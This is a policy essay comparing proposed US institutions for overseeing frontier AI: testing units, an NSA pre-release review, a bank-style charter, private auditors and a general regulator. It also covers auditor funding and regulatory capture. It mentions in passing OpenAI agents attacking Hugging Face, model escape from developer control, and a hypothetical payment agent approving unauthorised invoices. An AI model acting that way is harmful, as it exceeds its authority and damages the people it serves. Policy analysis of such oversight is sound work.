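Zandermann proposes his framework without reporting a trial or estimating its cost. Like Corsaro and Djouder, he overstates how much deployed models change by themselves, but the loan example does not depend on that claim.

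Workload is the bigger practical problem. Continuous data would produce more alerts, which would lengthen the review queue unless the supervisor also had more people to interpret them. Zandermann acknowledges that extracting useful signals is harder than collecting data, and that companies may withhold what supervisors need to see.

### What more reviewers did for drug approval

Nobody has yet measured what happens when an AI regulator gets many more staff, but the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is a useful precedent. In the 1980s and early 1990s, drug companies and patients complained that the agency took too long to review new drugs. Congress passed the Prescription Drug User Fee Act in 1992, which let the FDA charge companies for reviewing their applications. The agency used the money to hire reviewers and agreed to deadlines, initially 12 months for most standard applications and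 6 months for priority ones.

In 2002 the US Government Accountability Office reported that the number of reviewers had risen by about 77% in the Act's first eight years. The median approval time for standard new drugs fell from about 27 months in 1993 to 14 months in 2001. The added reviewers do not explain the whole drop, because approval times were already falling before the Act, which also introduced the deadlines. But a 2003 study in *Health Affairs* by Daniel Carpenter and colleagues linked faster reviews to the amount of funding for staff, whether it came from companies or from Congress.

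This is good evidence that adding skilled staff to an existing body can shorten a queue. It also suggests that an AI supervisor could get the same benefit from public money instead of fees from the companies it oversees.

The deadlines may have made approved drugs less safe. In a 2008 paper in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn found that the FDA approved an unusual number of drugs in the two months before a deadline. The odds of a later withdrawal for safety reasons were about 5.5 times as high for these drugs as for drugs approved at other times. Few drugs were withdrawn, so the estimate was very imprecise (95% confidence interval 1.3 to 27.8). FDA staff also disputed some of the data.

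In a 2012 study, Carpenter and other co-authors again found more safety problems among drugs approved just before a deadline. Difficult drugs may take longer to review and also be more dangerous, which could explain part of the pattern. But evidence from the FDA's advisory committees suggested that deadlines also cut short the last stage of deliberation. The overall rate of safety withdrawals changed much less, from 3.1% for drugs approved in the eight years before the Act to 3.5% for those approved in the eight years after it, according to the Government Accountability Office.

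The lesson for AI is that extra staff and a fixed deadline can have opposing effects. The executive order's 30-day period sets such a deadline for evaluators. If a model behaves strangely on day 28, they may have to choose between a hurried conclusion and none.

The precedent applies only partly to AI. A company cannot sell a new drug until the FDA approves it, so drug companies had a strong reason to pay for faster reviews. An AI developer can release its model before CAISI or AISI has finished testing it. More staff would let those bodies examine more models, but developers would still decide whether to wait for the results.

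### Pay and experts drawn from industry

One objection to building capacity is that governments can't compete with AI companies for staff. IFP bases its estimate on a salary of about $195,000, then the top of the ordinary federal scale in Washington. It accepts that senior researchers would have to earn more, which federal rules allow in special cases. Leading AI companies can pay their best researchers many times as much.

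Both testing units have hired excellent people despite the pay gap, probably because some experts care about public service or want to work on problems that companies neglect. But recruiting a few dozen people this way does not prove that a government could recruit several hundred. National authorities in smaller countries will have more trouble because they cannot offer early access to the most capable models.

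Governments can also borrow experts. The US Intergovernmental Personnel Act lets agencies bring in academics and other specialists temporarily. Ho and colleagues recommend using them to design evaluations and advise on purchases. This costs less than building a large permanent staff, but the experts take much of what they learned with them when they leave.

People who understand frontier models have often worked for the companies that build them. They may be too sympathetic to a former employer, or hope to work for it again. Excluding them would remove much of the available expertise and would not guarantee impartiality. According to Transformer, the White House removed Burns partly out of hostility to Anthropic, so the dismissal gave politicians more influence over the unit while distancing it from the company.

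Zandermann suggests more targeted safeguards for outside experts who advise supervisors, namely fixed terms, rotation and disclosure of conflicts of interest. Liu recommends research centres that operate under agreements restricting outside work, so they do not rely on money from the developers whose models they would assess. These measures reduce financial conflicts but do less about the assumptions people come to share by working in the same field.

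### Skill without authority

The suspension of Fable 5 shows that technical skill can have little influence on government decisions. According to Transformer, CAISSI appears to have tested the model days before the Commerce Department restricted it. Yet its results seem to have had little effect on the decision, which came out of a struggle among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. CAISSI had a clearer role later, when it checked the repair.

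AISI has achieved more through persuasion. Developers have reason to fix vulnerabilities before criminals find them, and they can fix many without an order from a regulator. Persuasion works less well, and legal power matters most, when a fix would delay a profitable release or when the developer and the evaluator disagree about how serious the problem is.

Legal power could make developers less willing to cooperate. Analysts told the Wall Street Journal that companies might reconsider how they release models if they feared national-security officials would slow them down. A legal right of access would reduce this problem because evaluators would no longer depend on invitations, but it would not make employees volunteer information that nobody had thought to request.

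Establishing the American unit in statute would solve only part of the problem. The House Science Committee's *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) would do this, making the unit harder for a president to abolish. But Transformer explains that the bill would mostly let the unit continue its current work with more stability and somewhat more money, without requiring developers to follow its advice.

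The body with the technical skills can be separate from the body with the power to decide. A law could let CAISSI assess a model and require the Commerce Department to consider the assessment and publish as much of it as security allows. Advisers could still overrule the experts, but the department would have to explain the decision publicly.

### Does existing law already supply the mandate?

Ho and colleagues argue that US law already requires federal agencies to keep evaluating their programmes, including those that use AI. The Government Performance and Results Act of 1993 makes agencies set goals, measure their performance and report on it. The Evidence Act of 2018 also makes them list the main questions they need to answer and plan studies to do so. Procurement rules let agencies demand prototypes, test products before buying and require suppliers to prove that quality has not declined.

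An agency could use these laws to run trials that benchmarks cannot replace. In Colorado, researchers ran a randomised trial of an AI tool that helps officials establish the facts in claims for unemployment benefits. The officials liked the tool, but it did not save them time, although the researchers had expected it to. A department that had asked only for user feedback might have bought the tool in the mistaken belief that it saved time.

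Agencies have mostly neglected these opportunities. The Department of Homeland Security reported 26 AI applications in 2024 that could affect people's rights, including facial recognition and tools for screening travellers, but its evaluation plan for 2025 mentioned none of them. One of its systems, which identifies travellers and cargo that may pose a threat, exceeded every performance target, but none of the targets measured its accuracy or how often it flagged innocent people.

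This neglect is partly due to a lack of resources. The US Treasury employs more than 100,000 people, but fewer than five work full-time on evaluation. A bipartisan commission recommended letting agencies set aside a small share of programme budgets for evaluation, but Congress left that out of the Evidence Act. Agencies also choose many of their own goals and decide which programmes are significant enough to study. Ho and colleagues therefore want both more money for evaluation and evaluators who are independent of the officials running a programme.

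Their argument weakens I1 where government agencies use AI themselves, because many of those agencies already have the authority to demand evidence and stop using a bad product. The argument applies much less to frontier models that developers release to the public, because these laws mainly cover what the government runs or buys. None of them would have let an agency order OpenAI to delay GPT-5.5.

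Purchasing gives the government some leverage over frontier developers, since a company that wants a federal contract may have to accept independent testing. Federal guidance from 2025 also forbids contract terms that stop agencies from sharing a supplier's test results internally. But a future administration can withdraw guidance without Congress's approval, and an agency that badly wants a product may not insist on strict terms.

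Even a statutory duty does not protect the people who carry it out. The federal Office of Evaluation Sciences completed more than 120 evaluations for agencies after 2015, with many of its experts on temporary assignment. The office no longer exists, although the Evidence Act is still in force.

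## New institutions and the designs proposed for them

Without creating a new body, Congress could give the American testing unit, CAISSI, more staff, a legal right to examine models and the power to block a release. But a new body could more easily have its own income instead of a yearly appropriation, pay more than the federal salary scale allows, and include people from outside government on its board. It would also start without a second duty, such as promoting the industry it supervises. Officials stopped CAISSI from publishing in June 2026, and they would find it harder to silence a body outside the Commerce Department.

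The events of that summer made AI companies want a standing body too. The Commerce Department put export controls on Fable 5, and the White House reportedly pressed OpenAI to hold back its next model. The government dropped both within weeks, after informal talks. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reports that industry leaders complained about such improvised decisions. In *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (2026), Asad Ramzanali and Anna Lenhart cite two legal scholars who call this "presidential regulation" and consider it less transparent, accountable and stable than statutes or ordinary rulemaking.

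### An industry-funded standards body

Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a Frontier AI Standards Body in July 2026 in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He modeled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that American brokerage firms fund and the SEC supervises. AI companies would provide most of the money, which Hassabis thinks must be substantial to attract the best experts and pay for large-scale testing. The board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers.

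The body would set benchmarks to decide which models count as frontier models. At first, developers would voluntarily share those models for up to 30 days before release, and could release them even if the testers had not finished. Once the tests had proved "effective and robust", a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. Hassabis does not say what would happen if testing overran at that stage, but the model would presumably have to wait.

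He also does not say who would decide that the tests were good enough to become compulsory, or by when. Kahn's *A FINRA for AI?* (2026) reports that Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI researcher, accepts the practical case for a voluntary start but wants a precise plan for ending the voluntary phase. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed skipping that phase. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that he wanted a federal agency like the Federal Aviation Administration, with the power from its first day to block a model.

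Hassabis told Axios he hoped the body would be operating before the end of 2026 (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*). The White House considered a similar plan in July, but Mark Zuckerberg of Meta reportedly told President Trump that a national AI regulator was a flawed idea. In early December, Ramzanali and Lenhart still listed Hassabis's body among the ideas people had proposed.

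### Government review before release

The American AI Security Act would make review compulsory from the start. Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced it in the House on 10 November 2026. According to MeriTalk, the NSA would examine each model the bill covers before its first release and again after any substantial modification. The developer would have to let the agency use the model and explain how it trained the model, how it tested the model's safety and how it plans to deploy it. The NSA would look for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons.

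The NSA would have 30 days to review a model, which it could extend by another 30. The developer could generally deploy the model only after carrying out the agency's recommendations, but it could go ahead if the government missed its deadline. Taxpayers would presumably pay for the reviews, since a government agency would conduct them. Gottheimer argues that outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the agency.

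Because of the rule about missed deadlines, public safety depends on the number of reviewers. Suppose the NSA has two teams, each review takes 30 days, and five developers submit models on the same day. The teams complete four reviews in 60 days, and the fifth developer may release its model without a review. If the law required approval instead, the fifth model would stay off the market until day 90. The public would be safer, but developers would have a strong reason to demand quicker reviews.

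The bill went to two House committees. If it does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats won both chambers in November (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*), but a Republican president can still veto what they pass.

### A charter to operate

Representative Pramila Jayapal has proposed licensing AI companies as well as reviewing their products. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) describes her National AI Charter Act, which is modeled on the licensing of national banks. Congress would approve charters for AI companies worth $1 billion or more, and a new National AI Charter Authority would approve charters for smaller companies. Companies would have to renew their charters every ten years, and charter fees would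 fund the authority.

Companies would have to prove in isolated government facilities that their high-risk systems are safe, and get federal approval before releasing them. Officials and certified nonprofits could also test systems already in use. Companies would have to build in an emergency shutdown that federal inspectors could trigger by direct order, and executives would certify compliance every quarter under penalty of perjury. If the authority delayed an approval, the system would presumably stay off the market.

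The charter would impose duties that have little to do with testing. Company boards would include a union representative and a public-interest advocate, and no company could own both AI systems and the infrastructure they run on. Jayapal released the proposal as a framework on 1 October and had not introduced a bill by late November. The framework does not define "AI company", which leaves unclear whether it would cover a bank or retailer that builds its own models. Congress would have to approve each large company's charter, which would give legislators a direct say over individual businesses and give those businesses a strong reason to lobby them.

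### Registered private auditors

A government can also leave the examination to private auditors and supervise them. Illinois's SB 315 will require frontier developers to hire independent auditors. In California, SB 813 concerns state oversight of the private organisations that verify AI risks, and AB 1405 concerns the enrolment of AI auditors. Ramzanali and Lenhart expect California to begin designating such organisations soon. Developers usually pay for these audits, and an unfavourable report does not affect a release unless someone with legal power acts on it. If the law requires audits on a fixed schedule rather than before each release, a late report would not delay a release either.

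House members Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a federal version as a discussion draft in June 2026. It would require audits twice a year by private organisations that the testing unit would certify, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Obernolte's FRONTIER Act, introduced the same month, also requires independent audits. It would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development, deployment or internal use if the model posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). In November Trahan was rewriting that bill and was prepared to advance it without Obernolte.

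Anthropic has privately given members of Congress its own draft bill. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) reports that evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would regularly review each large developer and its models. They would have to report certain imminent risks to the department within 72 hours. The department could stop a model only by persuading a federal judge in Washington that the model posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of causing over $1 billion in damage or killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. No other federal agency could suspend the model.

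This power is much weaker than the one Amodei proposed in July. Critics of the leaked draft doubt that anyone would ever meet its standard, and Anthropic has promised to rewrite parts of it. Baker Botts points out that no recently disclosed incident has caused harm on that scale. That alone doesn't make the standard impossible to meet, because the judge would be assessing a future risk. But the government would have struggled to use the power against Fable 5, since Anthropic could have shown the judge that weaker models found the same vulnerabilities.

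### A general digital regulator

Ramzanali and Lenhart think all these plans are too narrow. They borrow the idea of technical debt from programming, where a shortcut taken to meet a deadline makes every later change harder. Governments build up "regulatory debt" when they govern a new technology with laws written for other purposes instead of passing suitable ones.

Their main example is privacy. In 1973 a federal advisory committee recommended that nobody keep secret databases, that people be able to see and correct their records, and that organisations use data only for the purpose they collected it for. Congress put these principles into the Privacy Act of 1974, but the act covered only federal agencies. Later laws dealt with one scandal or industry at a time. Congress passed the Video Privacy Protection Act of 1988, for instance, after a reporter found out which videos a Supreme Court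 nominee had rented. AI companies now train models on data that those laws mostly don't protect.

Ramzanali and Lenhart want a new expert agency that would enforce rules on safety testing, transparency, competition and data protection. A 2023 Senate bill by Elizabeth Warren and Lindsey Graham, which never became law, gives some idea of what such an agency could do. It would have created a commission to license dominant digital platforms, including those that offer generative AI, and required their executives to certify compliance every year.

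The argument is persuasive about data and market power, where AI companies exploit gaps that predate them. It is weaker for dangerous abilities and behaviour. A proper privacy law in 1974 would not have stopped OpenAI's agents from attacking Hugging Face. Ramzanali and Lenhart accept that laws covering just a few frontier companies may be necessary today, although they consider such laws incomplete.

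| Design | Who pays | Access to models | What it may block | If a review overruns | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standards body | Mostly industry | Voluntary at first | At first nothing; later, frontier models that fail | Release goes ahead in the voluntary phase | Proposal |
| NSA review | Presumably taxpayers | Compulsory | Release, until the developer follows recommendations | Release goes ahead | Bill in committee |
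| Charter authority | Companies, through fees | Compulsory for high-risk systems | Release and continued use | Release presumably waits | Framework without a bill |
| Private auditors | Developers | Compulsory | Nothing themselves; the government may act | Release goes ahead | State laws; federal bill and drafts |
| General digital regulator | Probably taxpayers | Depends on the statute | Depends on the statute | Depends on the statute | Proposal |

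### One incident under five designs

Suppose a developer releases an AI agent that pays invoices for small businesses. It has passed every test. Two weeks later the developer notices that the agent has been approving payments the businesses never authorised. The losses come to $3 million and nobody is hurt.

Hassabis wants developers to work with the standards body on critical vulnerabilities after release, but he sets no deadline for reporting them, so the body would find out when the developer told it. In the voluntary phase, the body could only ask the developer to withdraw the agent. In the compulsory phase, it could perhaps revoke the agent's pass, although Hassabis specifies only a test before release.

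The NSA might never hear of the incident, because unauthorised invoice payments are not the kind of threat it would look for. Its review could even delay the repair. If the corrected model counted as a substantial modification, the developer would have to submit it for a review of up to 60 days. The developer could take the agent out of service in the meantime, or make a smaller, less effective repair that needed no review.

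Under Jayapal's framework, inspectors could order a shutdown on the day they learned of the payments. They might find out from tests of the system in use or from the next quarterly certificate, which could be almost three months away. A shutdown would protect customers quickly but would also stop the agent's legitimate payments.

Private auditors might not discover the problem until their next audit, which could be up to a year away in Illinois. Anthropic's draft requires developers to report major safety incidents to the Commerce Department, but it is unclear whether this one would qualify. The 72-hour rule for evaluators would not apply, because it covers only the most serious risks. The department could not get a court order, because $3 million is 0.3% of the damage the draft requires for one. The FRONTIER Act's emergency power would not help either, because the risk is not catastrophic.

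Customers would probably complain to a general digital regulator, since it would be the obvious place to go. It could treat the payments as a breach of consumer law without showing a threat to national security. How quickly it could act would depend on whether Congress let it issue temporary orders itself. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the nearest existing equivalent, usually has to ask a court for them.

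In all five designs, the developer or its customers know about the incident before the overseer does. Only Jayapal's framework clearly allows a same-day order, but it sets no short deadline for telling the inspectors. A better design would require prompt reports of unauthorised actions even when the damage was small, and let the regulator restrict one function, such as payments, without shutting down the whole system.

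### Who pays the examiner

Three of the designs rely on money from the companies being examined. In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy compare such arrangements to the way credit-rating agencies were funded before the 2008 financial crisis. The banks that issued mortgage-backed securities paid the agencies to rate them, so a strict agency risked losing the next contract to a rival. The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that Moody's gave its highest rating to nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities between 2000 and 2007. Moody's later downgraded 83% of the securities to which it had given that rating in 2006.

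Bad forecasts of house prices explain part of that failure, but older evidence better isolates the effect of who pays for ratings. Moody's began charging companies for rating their bonds in 1970, while Standard & Poor's charged investors until 1974. In a 2012 study, John Jiang, Mary Stanford and Yuan Xie found that Standard & Poor's rated the same bonds lower than Moody's did until it also began charging issuers, when the difference disappeared.

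This conflict of interest is hard to solve with penalties. In a hypothetical case, an auditing firm earns $2 million a year from a developer and expects to keep the contract for five years. If the developer would switch firms after an unfavourable report, reporting honestly would cost the auditor $10 million. If regulators catch one false report in ten, the penalty must exceed $100 million to make honest reporting more profitable. If a public body chose the auditor and paid a fixed fee, the auditor would lose nothing by reporting bad news.

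Esther Duflo and colleagues tried something similar in a field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. They assigned pollution auditors to some factories at random and paid the auditors from a central fund. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limits than auditors hired by the factories themselves, and the factories assigned to them reduced their pollution. The researchers also rechecked some readings and later paid auditors for accuracy, so the new source of payment was probably not the only cause.

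*AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) describes how companies have shaped their own AI audits. HireVue, which sells hiring software, advertised that it had passed a civil rights audit, but it had limited the audit's scope and required readers to sign a non-disclosure agreement. Pymetrics, another hiring company, chose the questions its auditors would answer. It had also lobbied for New York City's Local Law 144, which created a market for audits like these.

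FINRA has some protection against its members' influence. Public representatives must outnumber industry representatives on its board, and the SEC supervises its work. Even so, Senator Warren accuses it of favouring the brokers that fund it, and a former head of enforcement has said its fines are too low. In the first year that FINRA could label high-risk brokerages as "restricted", it labelled none. SLCG Economic Consulting identified at least 13 that it thought deserved the label, although SLCG advises law firms that bring securities cases and may have an interest in finding bad brokers. Nguyen and colleagues also warn that public board members can develop conflicts of interest over time.

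FINRA enforces nearly a century of securities law, and courts have linked its legitimacy to the SEC's supervision. An AI standards body with a board copied from FINRA's would have no comparable statute to enforce. According to Kahn, the SEC is the only federal agency with explicit statutory authority to delegate powers to self-regulatory bodies, which may be why the White House plan would have placed the AI body under it. But the SEC's experience is in financial markets, so it might struggle to tell whether the body had properly tested a model for biological risks.

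The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) is another possible model. Congress created it after the Enron accounting scandal to register the firms that audit public companies, set standards for them and inspect their work. Guha and colleagues cite research that found its inspections improved audit quality. The board expected to find deficiencies in about 40% of the audits it inspected in 2022. Critics think this shows that the board is too lenient, but its inspectors also found faults that the auditors' clients might never have noticed.

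### Access that depends on goodwill

An examiner with independent funding still needs access to the model. Nguyen and colleagues write that companies now grant access at their own discretion, one release at a time and under non-disclosure agreements. An evaluator that offends a developer may not be invited back. METR admitted that it was thinking about this risk when it investigated the Hugging Face attack.

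In September 2026 Amodei proposed that frontier companies give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public* reports that Anthropic planned to offer them desks, access badges and company laptops, and that Sam Altman of OpenAI quickly made the same commitment. Embedded evaluators could learn of the unauthorised payments in the example as soon as the developer's staff did. But they couldn't order the developer to act, and the developer could withdraw their access because it was granted voluntarily.

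A law could make evaluators' access permanent, but the evaluators might then grow too close to the people they work beside. According to Guha and colleagues, audits tend to be more accurate when the auditor has less history with the company. Rotating the evaluators would help, though each new team would need time to learn how the company works.

Nguyen and colleagues propose dividing the work and its funding into three parts. Only people with no financial connection to the industry would fund the specifications, which define what counts as safe and properly tested. AI companies would pay for shared testing infrastructure, perhaps through MLCommons, an engineering organisation that develops benchmarks. Institutions with a record of serving the public would carry out the evaluations. Nguyen and colleagues suggest pairing RAND, a research organisation experienced in classified work, with a civil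 rights group such as the Center for Democracy & Technology.

They would also tie funding to access in multi-year agreements, which would cover models that companies use only internally. A developer could not then quietly cut off funding or access after an unfavourable report. This would remove the threat that gave bond issuers their influence over rating agencies, though evaluation would still depend partly on industry money. Nguyen and colleagues do not say who would supply the neutral money for specifications. If Congress did, politicians could try to influence the standards instead of the companies doing so.

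Some of the proposed body's findings would be dangerous to publish. A detailed report on a model's hacking ability could help criminals, and a body with early access to every frontier model would be an obvious target for foreign spies. Nguyen and colleagues therefore suggest public ratings, confidential findings for the developer and classified details for officials. They want these levels of disclosure fixed at the start because governments tend to classify more and more when the limits are vague.

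### Whether governments can carry the designs out

Guha and colleagues examined four instruments that these designs combine: disclosure, auditing, registration and licensing. Registration notifies the government that a system exists, while licensing requires permission in advance. For each of the four, they asked whether the necessary technical methods exist and whether the government could administer it.

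| Instrument | Technical difficulty | Institutional difficulty | Possible side effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Some required information may be impossible to collect | Agencies need experts to verify it | Uneven burdens on companies |
| Registration | The criteria may not match the risk | Many systems, evasion and overlapping agencies | Less independent evaluation |
| Licensing | One standard must cover many uses and frequent updates | Agencies must approve, monitor and revoke licences | Fewer small competitors |
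| Auditing | Experts disagree on how to measure values such as fairness | Auditors need independence, access and training | High costs |

Licensing is easiest when the regulator knows what a product is for. The FDA, for example, can judge each medical device containing AI against a particular use. A general-purpose model has no single use, so the charter authority would have to decide what "safe" means for a system that may write poetry for one customer and control payments for another. It would also have to decide which updates need a new approval, as the NSA would under Gottheimer's bill.

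Auditing needs agreed standards, which can take decades to develop. The FBI and the federal standards agency began researching automated fingerprint matching in 1967. The first standard followed in 1986, but American airports and visa offices did not all collect ten fingerprints until 2008. People also apply written rules differently. In one study that Guha and colleagues cite, health inspectors who saw identical conditions disagreed 60% of the time about whether to report a major violation. Training and peer review made them more consistent.

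Without agreed standards, auditors could check whether a company follows its own rigorous controls, as auditors do for some cybersecurity certificates. Nguyen and colleagues similarly recommend certifying a developer's processes and monitoring instead of a single test result. Such a certificate would still be useful after a model changed. But it would mean little if the company had set itself weak controls, so an outside body would have to judge the controls as well.

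In 2024, Guha and colleagues could reasonably doubt that language models added much to what criminals could find on the internet. They compared ChatGPT's information about making biological weapons with Wikipedia's and found the two substantially similar. AISI's 2026 results make that doubt hard to maintain for hacking, because models can now carry out attacks as well as describe them. The administrative difficulties depend much less on how capable the models are.

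One proposal recommends starting with reports of adverse events, like those the FDA and aviation authorities collect. Such a system needs relatively little technical skill to set up and would show regulators which problems are becoming common. The proposal also recommends independent audits under a body like the PCAOB, because the government could not examine every system itself. The FTC has investigators and some AI expertise but, according to the proposal, could not run a full auditing programme.

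They advise against a single AI "superregulator", which puts them at odds with Ramzanali and Lenhart. At least eight federal agencies already have authority over some aspect of AI. A new general agency would know less than these agencies do about employment, finance or medicine, might recruit their best technical staff, and would need Congress to divide powers between it and them. These objections are much weaker against a small body that deals only with frontier models, because no federal agency yet has a statutory duty to review those models before release. The FDA could still decide whether a hospital may use a diagnostic tool built on a frontier model.

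## Arguments against structural reform

Building any of these bodies would take legislation, money and recruitment. The institution argument depends on governments being able to do this in time (I2) and on the result serving the public (I3), and critics doubt both premises. Some also argue that regulators would write rules before anyone knows what to measure, or that existing law already provides most of the oversight needed.

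### Institutions take years

The argument from delay runs as follows.

- Governments need years to set up an institution and bring its rules into force.
- AI systems change within months.
- Conclusion: the rules will arrive too late to govern the systems that prompted them.

Marchant's pacing problem also applies to institutional reform. Andrew Breeze, a director at Ofcom, told British parliamentarians in February 2026 that regulation could not keep pace with AI, Computer Weekly reports.

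The EU's AI Act is the critics' best example of how slow structural reform can be. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and legislators added rules for general-purpose models during the negotiations. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties have been taking effect in stages, as Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* explains. Duties for high-risk systems such as hiring tools were due to start on 2 August 2026. Six days before that date, an amending law called the Digital Omnibus moved them to 2 December 2027, more than six and a half years after the Commission's proposal. Duties for high-risk AI inside products such as toys and lifts will start on 2 August 2028, according to CADE Project's *AI Omnibus enters into force across the European Union*.

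The postponement for hiring tools alone lasts 16 months. Models' hacking ability would grow about tenfold in that time if it doubled every 4.7 months, as AISI estimated in February 2026. The basic questions about a hiring tool change much more slowly, so this comparison exaggerates the problem.

But the delay affected only part of the Act. The duties for general-purpose models started on schedule in August 2025, and the Commission gained its power to enforce them on schedule a year later. The Omnibus even expanded the AI Office's enforcement role, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The delayed high-risk duties depended on technical standards that were not ready and on national authorities that many member states had been slow to name. *Digital omnibus on AI*, an account of the proposal by the law firm CMS, defends the new dates by arguing that compliance must be "technically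 and institutionally feasible". Much of the delay therefore came from a design that needed many other bodies to finish their work first.

Governments can create technical capacity much faster than they can carry out structural reform. Britain launched AISI in November 2023, about six months after announcing the taskforce it grew out of. Germany's National Security Council decided on 8 June 2026 to set up a similar institute, according to LawAI's *Germany Establishes an AI Security Institute* (2026). However, AISI still has no power over releases, and legal power usually takes longer to establish than skilled staff take to recruit, which can happen within months.

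The time it takes to build a regulator is also a reason to start early. If it takes five years, a government that starts in 2027 will have a regulator in 2032, but one that first waits three years for proof that it needs one won't have it until 2035. *Radical Optionality*, a policy paper on governing AI under uncertainty, takes this view, but it assumes a real possibility that AI will transform society within ten years, and readers who reject that assumption have less reason to hurry.

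Ramzanali and Lenhart add that regulatory debt grows while governments wait. The US Federal Trade Commission, for example, has stretched its older powers to cover online privacy since the mid-1990s. Companies build their businesses around the gaps that remain, which makes a proper law harder to pass later.

### Capture by the industry

George Stigler's *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) is the classic argument that regulators end up serving the industry they oversee. Stigler wrote that, as a rule, an industry acquires its regulation, which is "designed and operated primarily for its benefit".

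- An industry has far more at stake in its own regulation than any single voter, so it makes more effort to influence politicians.
- Established firms can use a regulator's powers to keep out competitors.
- Conclusion: regulation will usually protect established firms.

Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago, used oil as an example. Import quotas cost American consumers about $5 billion a year in higher prices, although he thought the industry would have been just as happy with $2.5 billion in cash. He argued that refiners preferred quotas because they would have had to share the cash with every newcomer. He also pointed out that the Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed airlines, had not allowed any new trunk airlines since its creation in 1938.

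Applied to an AI regulator, the theory predicts that the biggest developers will favour licences, expensive tests and restrictions on substitutes such as models with public weights. A compliance bill of $20 million a year would be 0.1% of revenue for a company that earns $20 billion, but 20% for one that earns $100 million. In a similar case, the costs of the 2010 Dodd-Frank reforms of American banking led many smaller banks to leave the market, according to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022).

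The behaviour of AI companies in 2026 only partly fits the theory. The heads of OpenAI, SpaceX and Microsoft praised Hassabis's proposal for a standards body, as Stigler would have expected. But Zuckerberg, who also runs one of the richest companies in the industry, opposed a national regulator. Anthropic's leaked draft bill would override state laws on disclosure, evaluation and incident reporting, which looks more like an attempt to reduce regulation than an attempt to use it against competitors.

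Scholars have since found weaknesses in Stigler's evidence. He showed that in the 1930s, American states with longer railway hauls allowed heavier trucks, and inferred that railways had obtained strict limits where trucks competed with them on short routes. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, point out that sparsely populated states would have longer hauls and could also allow heavy trucks more safely. Within about a decade of Stigler's article, the United States had deregulated airlines and trucking and passed extensive environmental laws that industry opposed.

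In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and the historian David Moss argue that observers diagnose capture too easily. One often-cited piece of evidence is an 1892 letter in which the lawyer Richard Olney advised a railway president to keep the new railway commission because it would come to share the railways' view. The letter records Olney's prediction but does not show that it came true.

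In the book's conclusion, Moss and Carpenter, in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, distinguish weak capture from strong capture. Suppose a regulation brings benefits *B* at cost *K*, and industry influence reduces its value by *C*. If η is the smallest net benefit that would justify the regulation, capture is strong when

*B* − *K* − *C* < η

Suppose a testing rule prevents $100 million of harm a year and costs $60 million, for a net benefit of $40 million. If lobbying reduces that benefit by $15 million, the public still gains $25 million, so capture is weak and the best response is to repair the rule. If lobbying reduces it by $50 million, the public loses $10 million and would be better off without the rule. Moss and Carpenter suspect that such strong capture is rare. They also describe ways to limit industry influence, including independent experts, devil's advocates within an agency,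 official representatives for consumers, and reviews of an agency's failures to act.

The book's evidence offers AI reformers only limited reassurance because it comes from fields such as broadcasting, drugs, oil and mining, where outsiders could often get relevant knowledge without working for the leading firms. The book also describes cultural capture, in which officials sincerely adopt an industry's outlook. This would leave less evidence than a bribe and would be hard to detect in an AI regulator that recruited from a few developers. But an official who relies on a company for technical facts has not necessarily fallen under its influence, because even a public-spirited regulator needs information from companies in a complex field.

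Politicians, like industry, can distort an agency's work. One study in the book found that political appointees at the US mine safety agency affected enforcement beyond any influence from industry. CAISSI's informal reporting to a White House office raises the same concern, and consumer representatives would do little to prevent such interference.

Voluntary testing is at least as open to industry influence as regulation is. A developer does not need to capture METR or AISI, because it already decides what they may see and can stop inviting them. American agencies must also publish most draft rules for comment and defend their decisions in court, while private testing agreements carry no such duties. But a voluntary tester cannot keep anyone out of the market. If developers controlled one, the public would get flattering reports, though competitors could still release better models. Stigler's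 theory is therefore a stronger objection to licensing than to an inspectorate that only investigates and reports.

### Rules written too early

Another group of critics accepts that a regulator might be quick and honest but expects it to enforce the wrong thing.

- Nobody has a settled way to measure many AI hazards.
- A regulator has to enforce something, so it will choose what it can measure.
- Law is hard to change once companies and officials have organised their work around it.
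- Conclusion: early regulation will fix a bad measure in law.

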